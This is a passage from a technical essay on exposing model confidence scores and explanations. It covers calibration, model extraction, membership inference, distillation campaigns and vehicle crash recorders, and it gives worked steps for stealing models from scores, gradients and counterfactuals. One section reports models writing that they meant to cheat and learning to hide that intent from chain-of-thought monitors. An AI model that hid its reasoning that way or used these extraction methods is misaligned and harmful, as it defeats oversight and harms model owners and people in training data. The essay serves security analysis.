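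Engineers measure the problem by sorting predictions into bins by score and comparing each bin's average score with the share of its predictions that were right. Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions have an average score of 0.98 and 90% are right, while the other 400 average 0.70 and 68% are right. The expected calibration error is the average gap weighted by bin size, which here is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6 percentage points. A hospital with a threshold of 0.95 should care more about the 8-point gap in the top bin than about this average.

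Temperature scaling often corrects much of this. The developer divides the model's raw scores by a single number *T*, chosen using labelled examples kept out of training. For a two-class model with *T* = 2, a probability of 0.98 (odds of 49 to 1) becomes 0.875 (odds of 7 to 1). Guo and colleagues assume that later cases resemble the examples used to choose *T*, so a hospital that buys a new scanner should check the calibration again.

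### Recovering a model from its scores

The simplest model to copy is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability *p*. Reversing the conversion gives

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + *b*,

where *x* is the list of inputs, *w* the list of weights and *b* the constant. The left side, called the log-odds, can be calculated from the score, so each answer is a linear equation in the unknown weights. Suppose an online model estimates from two test results, each scaled from 0 to 1, the chance that a patient will need intensive care. An attacker sends three invented patients:

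| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Score *p* | ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2689 | −1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7311 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3775 | −0.5 |

The first row gives *b* = −1. The second gives *w*₁ − 1 = 1, so *w*₁ = 2, and the third gives *w*₂ = 0.5. The attacker now has the whole model. The three patients must not lie on one line. For example, a third patient at (0.5, 0) would add nothing about *w*₂.

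A model with *d* inputs takes *d* + 1 queries of this kind. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, needed 41 queries on average, and their copies agreed with the originals on every test input. The number of queries does not depend on how much data the owner paid to collect. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, since it divides *w* and *b* by *T* and the attacker recovers the divided values.

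Small neural networks have no such neat solution, but Tramèr and colleagues fit copies to their scores. With about 5,400 queries on average, the copies matched more than 99.9% of the originals' answers. For decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests, they used the score to identify the route an input had taken. They copied a credit-rating tree exactly in 1,150 queries.

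### Learning about the training data

Copying harms the model's owner, but confidence scores also expose the people in the training data, because they help attackers infer whether a particular record was used in training (membership inference). Training raises a model's confidence in its training examples, so it often gives them higher scores than similar records that were not used in training. An attacker who has someone's record can submit it and check whether the score is unusually high.

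Suppose 60% of training records get a confidence score above 0.99 but only 20% of other records do. If half the records the attacker tries were in the training data, a score above 0.99 raises the probability for that record from 50% to 75%. If only one in 100 was, the probability rises from 1% to about 3%. The threat is therefore greatest when the attacker already has good reason to suspect that someone's record was in the training data. If the model was trained only on patients with one disease, confirming that a person's record was used also confirms their diagnosis.

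An attacker can also use scores to reconstruct inputs, which researchers call model inversion. Against a face-recognition model, the attacker repeatedly makes small changes to a picture and keeps those that raise the score for a chosen person. If the model returned only a label, it would usually stay the same, and the attacker couldn't tell which changes helped. Tramèr and colleagues cite an attack that took about 20,600 queries to produce one recognisable face, or some 800,000 for all 40 people in the training set. They copied the model with 41,216 queries and ran the search on their copy, with results that looked the same. A company that doesn't mind its model being copied may therefore still have to limit its scores to protect the people in its training data. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) document in *SoK* that explanations can expose training data too.

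### Token probabilities in language models

A language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used these probabilities to recover the last layer of two OpenAI models for under $20 (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024).

The last layer turns an internal list of *h* numbers into a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. Every list of scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same *h* lists, even though the vocabulary is much larger than *h*. Once an attacker has collected more than *h* lists of scores from random prompts, each new one is a combination of earlier ones. Counting the independent lists reveals *h*, and the same calculation recovers the layer's weights, up to multiplication by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix.

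The service showed probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but customers could add a bonus to the raw score of any token they chose. Carlini and colleagues gave a large bonus to four tokens at a time, so that the service showed those four and a reference token. They then subtracted the bonus and repeated the process with the next four. OpenAI confirmed the sizes they recovered, which were 1,024 for the ada model and 2,048 for babbage.

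Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for one stolen layer and no obvious way to steal the next. OpenAI and Google still changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence the researchers had suggested was to stop customers from using the bonus and seeing probabilities in the same request, because having both made the attack ten times cheaper.

Access to token probabilities has since varied by model. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) reports access to only the 20 most likely tokens for OpenAI models such as GPT-4.1 Nano. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that no token probabilities were available from OpenAI's o3 and no usable ones from DeepSeek, so it omits part of its analysis for DeepSeek. Withholding these probabilities therefore also makes it harder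 for outsiders to check calibration.

Uncalibrated token probabilities are a poor safety signal. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) describes a language model that put nearly all its probability on one of several possible states, apparently because the prompt contained two literal cues for it. A reference calculation that combined all five pieces of evidence favoured another state. Calibration on separate data removed much of the difference between the model's probabilities and the reference.

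People can now copy a chatbot by training another model on its written answers alone, so removing token probabilities would do little to stop this kind of copying. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Caliber* that Anthropic described coordinated campaigns to reproduce the abilities of its model Claude through more than 16 million interactions from about 24,000 accounts.

### What the defences cost

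The stronger case for restricting scores concerns classifiers, which return a choice from a fixed list. Providers have four main defences:

| Defence | Effect on copying | Cost to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Round the score | None at four or five decimals in Tramèr and colleagues' tests on logistic models; some at two or three | Users cannot tell close cases from clear ones |
| Return only the top label | About 50 to 100 times as many queries for logistic models | Users cannot set a handover threshold |
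| Add random noise | A copy's accuracy fell from about 60% to 50% in one test by Wang and colleagues, until the attacker repeated each query | Wrong answers, especially in close cases |
| Limit queries | Little for small models, which take dozens of queries to copy | A busy hospital may reach the limit |

Attackers who saw scores rounded to two or three decimals still did far better than those who saw only labels. Rounding to one decimal hinders attackers more, but it can mislead users. A score of 0.96 becomes 1.0, and a score of 0.94 becomes 0.9. The software can still apply a handover threshold of 0.95, because scores round up from that point, but it could not apply a threshold of 0.97. A radiologist can't see that either score was close to 0.95, and 1.0 looks like certainty. If 10,000 cases displayed as 1.0 have a true average of 0.98, about 200 of them are wrong.

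A better way to make scores coarse is to choose the bins around the decisions people have to make. The service could use bins such as 0.90–0.95, 0.95–0.98 and above 0.98, and show the share of past cases in each bin that were right. Guo and colleagues describe this method, histogram binning, as a way to calibrate scores. If 99% of past cases in the top bin were right, the service would show 0.99 instead of 1.0.

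An attacker can overcome rounding to any fixed steps. A score rounded to one decimal changes from 0.7 to 0.8 exactly where *p* is 0.75 and the log-odds are ln 3, or about 1.10. By repeatedly halving the interval that contains this point, the attacker can locate it to within a millionth of the input's range in about 20 queries and obtain a nearly exact equation. Three such points, not all from the same step, would reveal the two-input model above in about 60 queries instead of three.

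Noise is more harmful because it changes the answers. Wang and colleagues add random noise to a model's raw scores, choosing the amount so that the model keeps a set share of its accuracy. In their image test, the service kept 75% of its accuracy and the attacker's copy reached 50%. When the attacker sent each image 16 times and averaged the answers, the copy reached 60.4%, almost the 60.5% possible without noise. Reusing the same noise for a given input held the copy at 50.3%, although an attacker could still average over slightly altered images.

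Suppose a two-class service adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the log-odds, and cases scoring below 0.95 go to a radiologist. A case with a true score of 0.96 would go to the radiologist unnecessarily 41% of the time, and a case with a true score of 0.80 would go unreviewed about 6% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that noise changed language models' answers most often where the models were least sure. At the 75% setting on a multiple-choice test, it changed 39% of answers overall and 60% in the fifth of questions where the top two answers were closest.

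They therefore add noise only for accounts that a detector has flagged, and advise against adding it in safety-critical uses. The detector is the weak point because, as they acknowledge, heavy legitimate use can look like copying. A hospital that sends thousands of similar scans might well be flagged.

Query limits at least leave the answers correct. But 16 million interactions spread over 24,000 accounts come to only about 670 each, which many honest customers would exceed. Carlini and colleagues point out that detecting such groups of accounts requires pooling everyone's query records, which creates a privacy risk. A hospital is also most likely to reach a limit when it is busiest, so the provider would need to allow for emergencies.

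### Attacks that use only labels

Attackers can copy a model without seeing its confidence scores. For a two-class logistic model, they search for inputs where the answer flips, which happens where *w*·*x* + *b* = 0. Enough of these points reveal the weights up to a common factor, so the copy makes the same decisions but cannot reproduce the scores. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average. For models with more than two classes, repeatedly retraining a copy on the inputs it classified with the least confidence took about 26,000 queries.

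Google then set a minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries for models whose owners charged for access. At that price, those attacks would cost about $1 and $13. Hiding the scores would have made the theft 50 to 100 times as expensive, but still cheap. It would also have prevented honest users from using a handover threshold.

The security argument for hiding confidence scores is better for larger models, where each query costs more and a thief needs many more of them. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 108,000 queries on average to copy their small neural networks from labels alone, 20 times as many as with scores, and the copies were slightly worse. They doubted that making even more queries would save a thief money compared with paying to use the service.

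Recent tests are mixed on how much confidence scores help someone copy a model. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes copying a medical-image classifier by training new models on its answers to unrelated pictures. The copy trained on labels reached 40% accuracy and the one trained on scores reached 37%, compared with 86% for the original. Because both copies were poor, this is weak evidence about how much scores would help a thief with suitable images. Wang and colleagues had suitable images and report 60.5% accuracy both for copies trained on clean labels and for copies trained on clean scores.

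Labels alone are also much less useful to someone trying to invert a model or test whether a record was in its training data. For a small model trained on medical records, protecting privacy may therefore be a better reason to restrict scores than preventing model theft.

### Full scores inside, coarse scores outside

Redesigning the system can keep the safety benefit, because the score is often used by other software rather than by the person who asked for the answer. In a driverless car, the detector can pass its full score to an on-board monitor that decides whether to brake or rely on radar, while the passenger's screen and any outside connection receive only the result. Someone trying to steal the model would then have to open the car and read the signals between its components. This is harder than sending queries over the internet, though the thief may own the car.

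An online service can do something similar by applying the threshold itself. The hospital agrees a threshold of 0.95 with the provider, and each answer comes back with an instruction to accept it or refer it to a radiologist. The provider must not let the hospital change the threshold with each request, because anyone with a login could then send the same scan with thresholds of 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, and work out the score to within 0.001 in ten queries. Even a fixed threshold helps someone copy the model, because it adds a second point where the answer changes. This reveals the scale of the weights, which can't be learned from labels alone.

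This arrangement also hides how close a case was, which the radiologist may want to know when deciding what referral to read first. A provider could give exact scores to hospitals under contract and bins to anonymous users. The thief would then need a hospital's login or a contract to get exact scores.

Before restricting access to confidence scores, a provider can measure how much they help someone steal the model. Its staff can train one copy on the model's labels and another on its full scores, using the same number of queries for each, and compare the two. They can then rerun past cases with the coarse scores and count the errors that would not have been referred. If the two copies are equally good, theft is no reason to withhold the full scores, and the provider only has to weigh the privacy of its training data against those errors.

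## Showing users why a model decided as it did

A radiologist who sees a score of 0.98 knows that the model's confidence is high, but not what in the scan produced it. An explanation can show her. The classifier that told bears from dogs by the snow behind them could have kept giving confident, correct answers until someone tried it on a picture without snow. A heat map of the pixels that influenced it would have revealed its reliance on snow much sooner. Explanations can also help people contest decisions they think are wrong, and help investigators work out why a car's detector missed a pedestrian.

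Several laws require explanations, mostly for decisions about individuals. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in important automated decisions. The EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation of some decisions that organisations make with high-risk systems. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the rejection, at least on request.

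In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer whom a phone company had turned down after an automated credit check. The court held that handing over a complicated formula would not be enough to explain the decision. It suggested that the credit agency could explain how much the result would have changed with different personal data. If the agency thinks this would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The agency's concern can be reasonable, because some explanations reveal nearly the whole model.

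### Attributions and counterfactuals

One common kind of explanation, feature attribution, gives each input a number for how much it influenced the answer. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when each input changes slightly. SHAP and LIME are also popular. SHAP divides the difference between this prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. LIME fits a simple model to the original model's answers on slightly altered versions of the case, then uses the simple model's weights as the scores.

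A counterfactual describes a small change that would have altered the decision, such as "you would have been accepted if your income had been €2,000 higher". Counterfactuals help applicants who want to know what to do next, while attributions help engineers check whether the model relies on the right factors. Vidal and Ferry (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that explanations can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation.

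Explaining a score by its gradient can reveal a model's weights. The online model that estimated a patient's need for intensive care from two test results had log-odds of 2*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂ − 1, and an attacker needed three queries to recover it from scores alone. The gradient of the log-odds is (2, 0.5) for every patient, which is the list of weights. If the service returns the gradient of the probability *p* instead, every weight is multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*), which the attacker can calculate from the score and divide out. With either gradient, the attacker can then use the score to find the constant, so one query is enough instead of three, or instead of 31 for a model with 30 inputs.

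Now suppose the service returns the nearest counterfactual for a patient at (0.2, 0.2), who the model predicts will not need intensive care. That counterfactual is at about (0.435, 0.259), on the decision boundary. The shortest route to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the change, (0.235, 0.059), has the same 4:1 ratio as the weights. The attacker now knows the whole decision rule from one counterfactual, though not the scores. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of recovery for linear classifiers in general.

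Real services usually reveal less. A lender would suggest a higher income but not a younger age, and a counterfactual that changes only one input gives a point on the boundary but not the boundary's direction. An attacker could find the same point from labels alone in about 20 queries, using a halving search like the one that defeats rounded scores, so the counterfactual saves only those queries.

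### How much faster copying becomes

Oksuz and colleagues compared 25 studies of attacks that use explanations: 13 on model extraction, nine on membership inference and four on reconstructing personal data, with one study counted twice. Some of the extraction results were:

| Explanation | Model copied | Result with explanations | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Small network that reads handwritten digits | 95% accuracy after 10 queries | 1,000 queries with labels only |
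| Gradients | Larger network that classifies small photographs | 81% accuracy after 2.5 million queries | 20 million queries with scores only |
| Counterfactuals | Income predictor trained on census data | About 93% agreement with the original after 1,000 queries | In one comparison, an attack with eight times as many labels did worse |
| Heat maps | Networks that classify small photographs | 7 to 9 percentage points more accurate | The same attack without heat maps |

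The first row exaggerates the difference, because queries can return different amounts of information. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so ten gradients contain 7,840 numbers, compared with 1,000 for 1,000 labels. But a company that counts queries to catch thieves would still see only ten queries.

Explanations help attackers less when they omit the detail an attack needs. Smoothed gradients worked for attackers on simpler images but were less effective on the small photographs. LIME and SHAP values for individual pixels did not help one attack copy image models. Explanations that give users more detail also tend to leak more about the model. If a lender offers several counterfactuals so that applicants can choose the easiest, each one reveals another part of the model's decision boundary.

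### Cutpurse

Many attacks in these studies combine explanations with a cleverer way of choosing queries, so their success does not show what the explanations contributed. Oksuz and colleagues define the leak as

Δ = *M*(with explanation) − *M*(without),

where *M* measures the attack's success, and the attacker has the same data, method and number of queries in both cases.

Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUTPURSE*, applied that kind of test to Autolycus, an earlier attack by Oksuz and colleagues. Autolycus starts from a few known records, requests an explanation of each, changes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, and queries the model again. A LIME explanation also contains "bin edges". If it shows that blood pressure between 120 and 140 raised the risk, an attacker may try values just below 120 and just above 140.

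The experiments covered six tables of data and five types of model, for 30 combinations. Replacing the ranking with a random choice of inputs made no consistent difference. On average, copies made with SHAP rankings agreed with the original model 0.16 percentage points less often than copies made with random choices, and those made with LIME rankings 0.64 points less often. Using the bin edges raised agreement by 6.7 points on average, and by 41 points in one case.

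But by default LIME places its bin edges at the quartiles of its background data, which don't depend on the model. Magara and colleagues calculated quartiles from the attacker's own records and got the same benefit. On the data with the largest gains, one record per class was enough. They then built Cutpurse, which adds more varied queries and a search for the decision boundary, and uses no explanations.

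| Attack | Average agreement with the original |
|---|---|
| Random changes, no explanations | 68.8% |
| Autolycus with rankings only | 69.6% |
| Autolycus with rankings and bin edges | 76.3% |
| Cutpurse, no explanations | 80.1% |

Each attack could use at most 1,000 queries. A provider that removes the bin edges therefore withholds information from honest users and stops only attackers who do not adapt.

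The finding has limits. The attacker had records similar to the training data, saw the model's probabilities and knew its type. When the attacker had records from only about a third of the classes, the service's bin edges were worth about 5 points more than the attacker's own. Autolycus also beat Cutpurse on entirely categorical data. The study did not test gradients or counterfactuals, for which the worked example above shows a real gain. A company can probably publish LIME or SHAP values for simple tabular data without making theft much easier, but it should be far more careful with raw gradients.

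### What explanations reveal about people

Explanations can help with membership inference even if the service hides its scores. The gradient of the probability shrinks as the model becomes more confident, because it includes the factor *p*(1 − *p*), which falls from 0.21 at a score of 0.70 to about 0.01 at 0.99. Models tend to be more confident on their training records, so an unusually flat explanation suggests that the record was one of them. An early study in Oksuz and colleagues' collection used the variance of the explanation's values this way.

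The distance from a record to its counterfactual can also reveal whether the record was in the training data, because training tends to push the decision boundary away from training records. On one set of home-loan data, an attack based on this distance identified 5.1% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of others. If half the records an attacker tries were in the training data, a flagged record has about an 84% chance of being one of them. In several other tests, the attack did little better than guessing. *Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect with brain-wave recordings, where counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%.

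A third risk is that an explanation can reveal the data of the person who asked for it. In a linear model, the SHAP value of an input is its weight times the difference between the input and its average. Suppose the first test result has a weight of 2 and an average of 0.3, and a patient's report lists its contribution as +0.8. Anyone who knows these values can calculate that the result was 0.3 + 0.8 ÷ 2 = 0.7, even if the report omits it. Researchers have run approximate versions of this attack on explanation services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Protecting the training data would not prevent this, because the patient's data was not in it.

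Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five routes by which an attacker may get an explanation, and each needs its own control:

| Route | Possible control |
|---|---|
| The service returns it with the answer | Release less detail, and check who is asking |
| The attacker works it out from ordinary answers | Protect the answers too |
| Another person's report leaks, or that person shares it | Encrypt stored reports and delete them early |
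| Somebody has inside access during training or debugging | Restrict that access |
| The company publishes a simplified copy of the whole model | Test the copy first, because nobody can recall it |

Switching off explanations closes only the first route completely.

### Explanations with privacy protection

*DeepLeak* (Benhmida and colleagues, 2026) measured membership leakage in 15 explanation methods, then limited the size of the numbers in the explanations, hid some of them or added noise. These changes cut the leakage by 46.5% to 95%, and explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. The results cover only membership leakage. In a test on model copying, a simple distortion of the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

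*Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Dara and colleagues, 2025) compared three places to add protection against an attacker who infers a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, from an explanation. Adding noise to the finished explanation worked best, cutting the attack's success by up to 49% without changing the model's accuracy. Synthetic training data helped in about half the cases. Differentially private training helped in 44% of cases and lowered accuracy by up to 37 points. Automatic measures of how faithfully the noisy explanations reflected the model mostly stayed stable, but they do not show whether a user such as a nurse could still use the explanations.

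Private training has an advantage over noise, because a mathematical guarantee that covers the model also covers any explanation computed from that model alone. It does not protect the patient whose case the service explains, or stop anyone from copying the model.

Adding noise to a counterfactual explanation is riskier, because people act on the advice. A loan applicant who needs to earn €2,000 more might be told €1,500, earn it and be rejected again. The lender could instead always round up, say to the next €1,000, which would keep the advice true but sometimes make it more demanding than necessary.

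### The reasoning text of language models

Many recent language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Safety researchers use this text as a kind of explanation. OpenAI found that its models often wrote outright that they meant to cheat on a task, in phrases such as "Let's hack", and that a second model reading the text could flag this. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

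However, the method is fragile. OpenAI also found that if developers train directly against bad reasoning, models can learn to hide their intent and keep misbehaving. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that 40 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, feared losing this way of seeing how models reach decisions.

Developers also have a commercial reason to hide a model's reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it showed users a summary of the reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Rivals can use the full text for distillation, which means training one model on another's output. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that one small model scored 57.7% on school mathematics problems after training on full reasoning and 5.2% after training on final answers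 alone. Larger models that can already reason may gain less.

Disputes over such copying began in earnest in January 2025, when OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on output from OpenAI's models. In February 2026, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) named three Chinese companies as the source of the campaigns to copy Claude. It reported over 13 million exchanges from MiniMax, 3.4 million from Moonshot and 150,000 from DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces training text even when the real reasoning is hidden.

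By the summer, attackers were trying to extract the hidden text. OpenAI's service gives customers the reasoning as an encrypted block, which they send back with their next request. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, one method was to take a block from one conversation and ask a model in another to decrypt it. OpenAI logged 16,000 such extraction requests from more than 4,000 users before it stopped the campaign on 28 July, but did not disclose how many succeeded. Independent researchers had shown in early July that a similar trick worked against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

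OpenAI stressed in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published that September, that nobody had broken its encryption. It has since reported in *Combatting adversarial distillation* that its newest safeguards cut the success rate of such extraction from 54.0% to 0.2% in its own tests.

The independent research is good evidence that the attacks were possible, but the evidence about who carried them out is weaker because it comes from competitors of the accused. Moonshot denied in July that it had built its Kimi K3 model by distillation. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has independently published server logs or training data supporting the latest allegations. TechInformed quotes an analyst at the think tank RAND who suggested that Anthropic may have gone public partly to support limits on chip sales to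 China.

OpenAI and Anthropic also argue for hiding a model's reasoning on safety grounds, though safety is a reason to show it too. A model copied by training on the original's answers, like a stolen one, may lack the original's safeguards. Even if those answers were only harmless coding help, the copy could assist an attacker whom the original would refuse.

How well hiding a model's reasoning prevents copying depends on what the summaries still reveal. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's study, models trained on exact reasoning outperformed those trained on summaries. But *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that this advantage can disappear. In its experiments, a language model expanded the summaries into approximate reasoning. After reinforcement learning, a student model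 trained on this expanded text did about as well as one trained on the real reasoning. OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning, which may explain the difference.

Summaries also have drawbacks for users. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), they can contain invented content and leave out key steps. O'Shei, a software developer, argues that customers need the full text to notice when an agent is going wrong, before it does something destructive.

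One compromise is to rewrite the reasoning so that people can follow it but models trained on it learn little. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, remove the model's self-talk and reorder its intermediate conclusions. Student models of several sizes performed worse when trained on the rewritten reasoning. However, someone investigating an agent may need the self-talk, because it may be where the agent's plan first appeared.

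### Full explanations for fewer people

If a company has kept the input and the exact version of the model, it can compute a gradient or a counterfactual months later and give it to an accident investigator in confidence, without showing explanations to every user. This protects the model well but is slow. It doesn't help a nurse who has to decide now, and a customer who wants to contest a refused contract has to wait for a court or regulator to examine the material.

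A language model provider can keep the model's full reasoning to itself and run its own monitor on it. Customers then depend on that monitor, and would at least need to be alerted when it flags one of their agents. Providers could also share the full reasoning with customers they have vetted, but attackers pose as legitimate customers. Anthropic found that fraudulent accounts most often came through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, so it tightened verification there, and honest students and researchers now face more checks. Toner (2026), in testimony to a US Senate committee, described this as a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping access easy.

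Query limits do little to stop attacks that need only a few queries. They work against distillation only if companies can connect the accounts involved. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies now share information about distillation campaigns. Anthropic claims that its newer safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by about 90% to 99%, according to IBTimes UK.

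For decisions about individuals, tying each explanation to a real application can work better than limiting queries. A lender can give each applicant one counterfactual about their own case and refuse queries about invented people. This makes a complicated model much harder to copy, but it won't protect a linear model, whose rule may be clear from the first few explanations.

A lender with such a simple model might as well publish it. Vidal and Ferry point out that people can inspect a simple model directly, which makes its errors easier to find. Publishing the model would also show applicants exactly how to qualify. That is fine if they respond by paying off a debt, but some would misstate their income instead, so the lender would have to check what they declare.

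## How much vehicles and high-risk AI systems should record

After an accident, investigators can explain a model's mistake only from records. They cannot rerun the accident, and the company may have replaced the model several times since, so they want the sensor data, the model's version and its outputs.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, allows an organisation to collect only the personal data that its purpose needs (data minimisation), and to keep them in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). A large store of recordings is also a valuable target for data theft.

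### What the logs showed in Tempe

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious American transport accidents, could reconstruct what the software did in the crash because the driving computer had logged it.

According to the board's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched several times between labelling her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. After each switch it ignored her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would cross in front of the car. It recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but a built-in delay, meant to prevent needless braking, took up one of those seconds.

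An ordinary crash recorder would at best have shown that the car was travelling at about 40 miles an hour and did not brake hard. The record would have looked the same if the radar had broken or the detector had never found her, and each fault needs a different repair.

Simpler records can be enough to answer simpler questions. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) refers to the agency's inquiry into Toyota cars that had allegedly sped up by themselves. Crash recorders helped establish the root causes because much of the dispute was about the positions of the pedals.

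### Crash recorders

An event data recorder usually shares a module with the airbag controls. It copies signals such as speed into temporary memory and keeps overwriting the oldest values. If the car's speed changes sharply or an airbag fires, the recorder saves the contents permanently. A capacitor supplies power in case the crash cuts off the battery.

The American rule, Part 563, sets the minimum data a vehicle's recorder must save, but does not require carmakers to fit one. NHTSA estimates that 99.5% of light vehicles from model year 2021 have a compliant recorder. Every recorder must save speed, accelerator or throttle position, and braking from before the crash. If it also saves engine speed, anti-lock braking, stability control or steering, those data must meet the same standard.

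The 2024 rule raised that standard from five seconds at two samples a second to 20 seconds at ten samples a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) then postponed the change, which will cover 25% of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles from September 2028 and all of them from September 2031.

There is good evidence that five seconds of recording was too short. In a study for NHTSA, the old recorders missed the start of the driver's steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of crashes in which the car left the road. Twenty seconds covered nine in ten of the driver manoeuvres studied. With intersection crashes excluded, 12.3 seconds would have been enough.

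General Motors thought eight seconds of recording was more than enough, and SAE, the engineers' professional body, objected that the extra time would mostly capture normal driving. SAE also asked for a clear public benefit to weigh against the loss of privacy. NHTSA could not quantify the safety benefit, but it estimated the cost at only $0.87 to $2.20 per recorder.

The loss of privacy also looks small, because the recorder keeps those seconds only after a crash or a similar event. The data could still hurt a driver by showing that he ran a red light. On this concern, NHTSA points to the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, which makes the data the property of the car's owner or lessee. Anyone else needs consent, a court order or another listed exception, such as safety research that does not disclose the owner's identity.

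UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), whose technical requirements the EU applies, keeps the older requirement to record five seconds at two samples a second but covers many more signals. One of these is whether automatic emergency braking was off, faulty, warning or braking, which manufacturers can choose whether to record under Part 563. The regulation excludes the vehicle identification number, the driver's details, the date, the location, audio and video. These exclusions give little protection against somebody who plugs a reader into a known car, but they matter more if a copy of the data ends up in a database.

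Both recorders can miss a collision with a pedestrian, the accident that a perception error is most likely to cause. They save data if the car's speed changes by 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. A 2,000 kg car that hits an 80 kg pedestrian at 63 km/h, roughly the speed in the Tempe crash, loses only about 63 × 80 ÷ 2,080 = 2.4 km/h. The UN rule therefore adds a trigger for devices that protect people outside the car, such as a bonnet that lifts on impact, but this covers only cars that have such a device.

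### Recording who was driving

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) requires another kind of record for cars with automated lane keeping, in which the system steers and controls the speed for long periods. The recorder, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving, adds an entry when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or has a serious failure. Each entry has a date, a time to the second and, where relevant, a reason.

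A commuter who switches the system on and off twice a day creates four entries a day, or fewer than 1,000 a year. The log can show that the system was driving and had not prompted the driver to take over, but not whether it had detected a pedestrian.

Which data count as necessary depends on what the recorder is for. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the UN working group's two aims were to monitor overall safety and to identify when the system was in control. Liability could be a further use but not the main one. A few timestamps are enough to identify who was driving, but monitoring safety requires much more data.

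Germany's Road Traffic Act also requires a record of the car's position each time control passes between driver and system. The record must be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident.

The UN's vehicle forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A March proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have required images from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it. Seven seconds would have covered the whole sequence in Tempe. The forum amended the recording specifications again before adoption.

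### Twenty seconds against every hour

A signal sampled ten times a second produces about 200 values in 20 seconds and 36,000 in an hour of continuous recording. Over a year with 300 hours of driving, that is 10.8 million values for a single signal, most of them from journeys without incident.

Images contain even more data. One uncompressed colour picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about 6.2 million values, as many as a speed signal produces in 172 hours. At ten pictures a second from one camera, the 14 seconds in the March proposal would come to about 870 million values before compression. The pictures would also show people on the pavement.

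| Record | What it can show about a missed pedestrian | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds of speed, pedals and steering | Whether the car slowed or swerved | Whether the software detected anybody |
| Automated-driving log | Whether the system was driving and had asked for help | Why it did not brake |
| The detector's outputs and model version | What the software reported, and when | Whether the sensors had a clear view |
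| Sensor data and model version | Whether the person was visible, and what the model reports when engineers rerun it | How often the same error happens without a crash |
| Continuous sensor data and outputs | All of the above, including near misses | Little, but it also records where the owner goes |

Rerunning works only if engineers have also kept the settings and any data the software stored from earlier frames. In Tempe, much of the fault lay in how the software handled a sequence of labels, which a single picture would not have reproduced.

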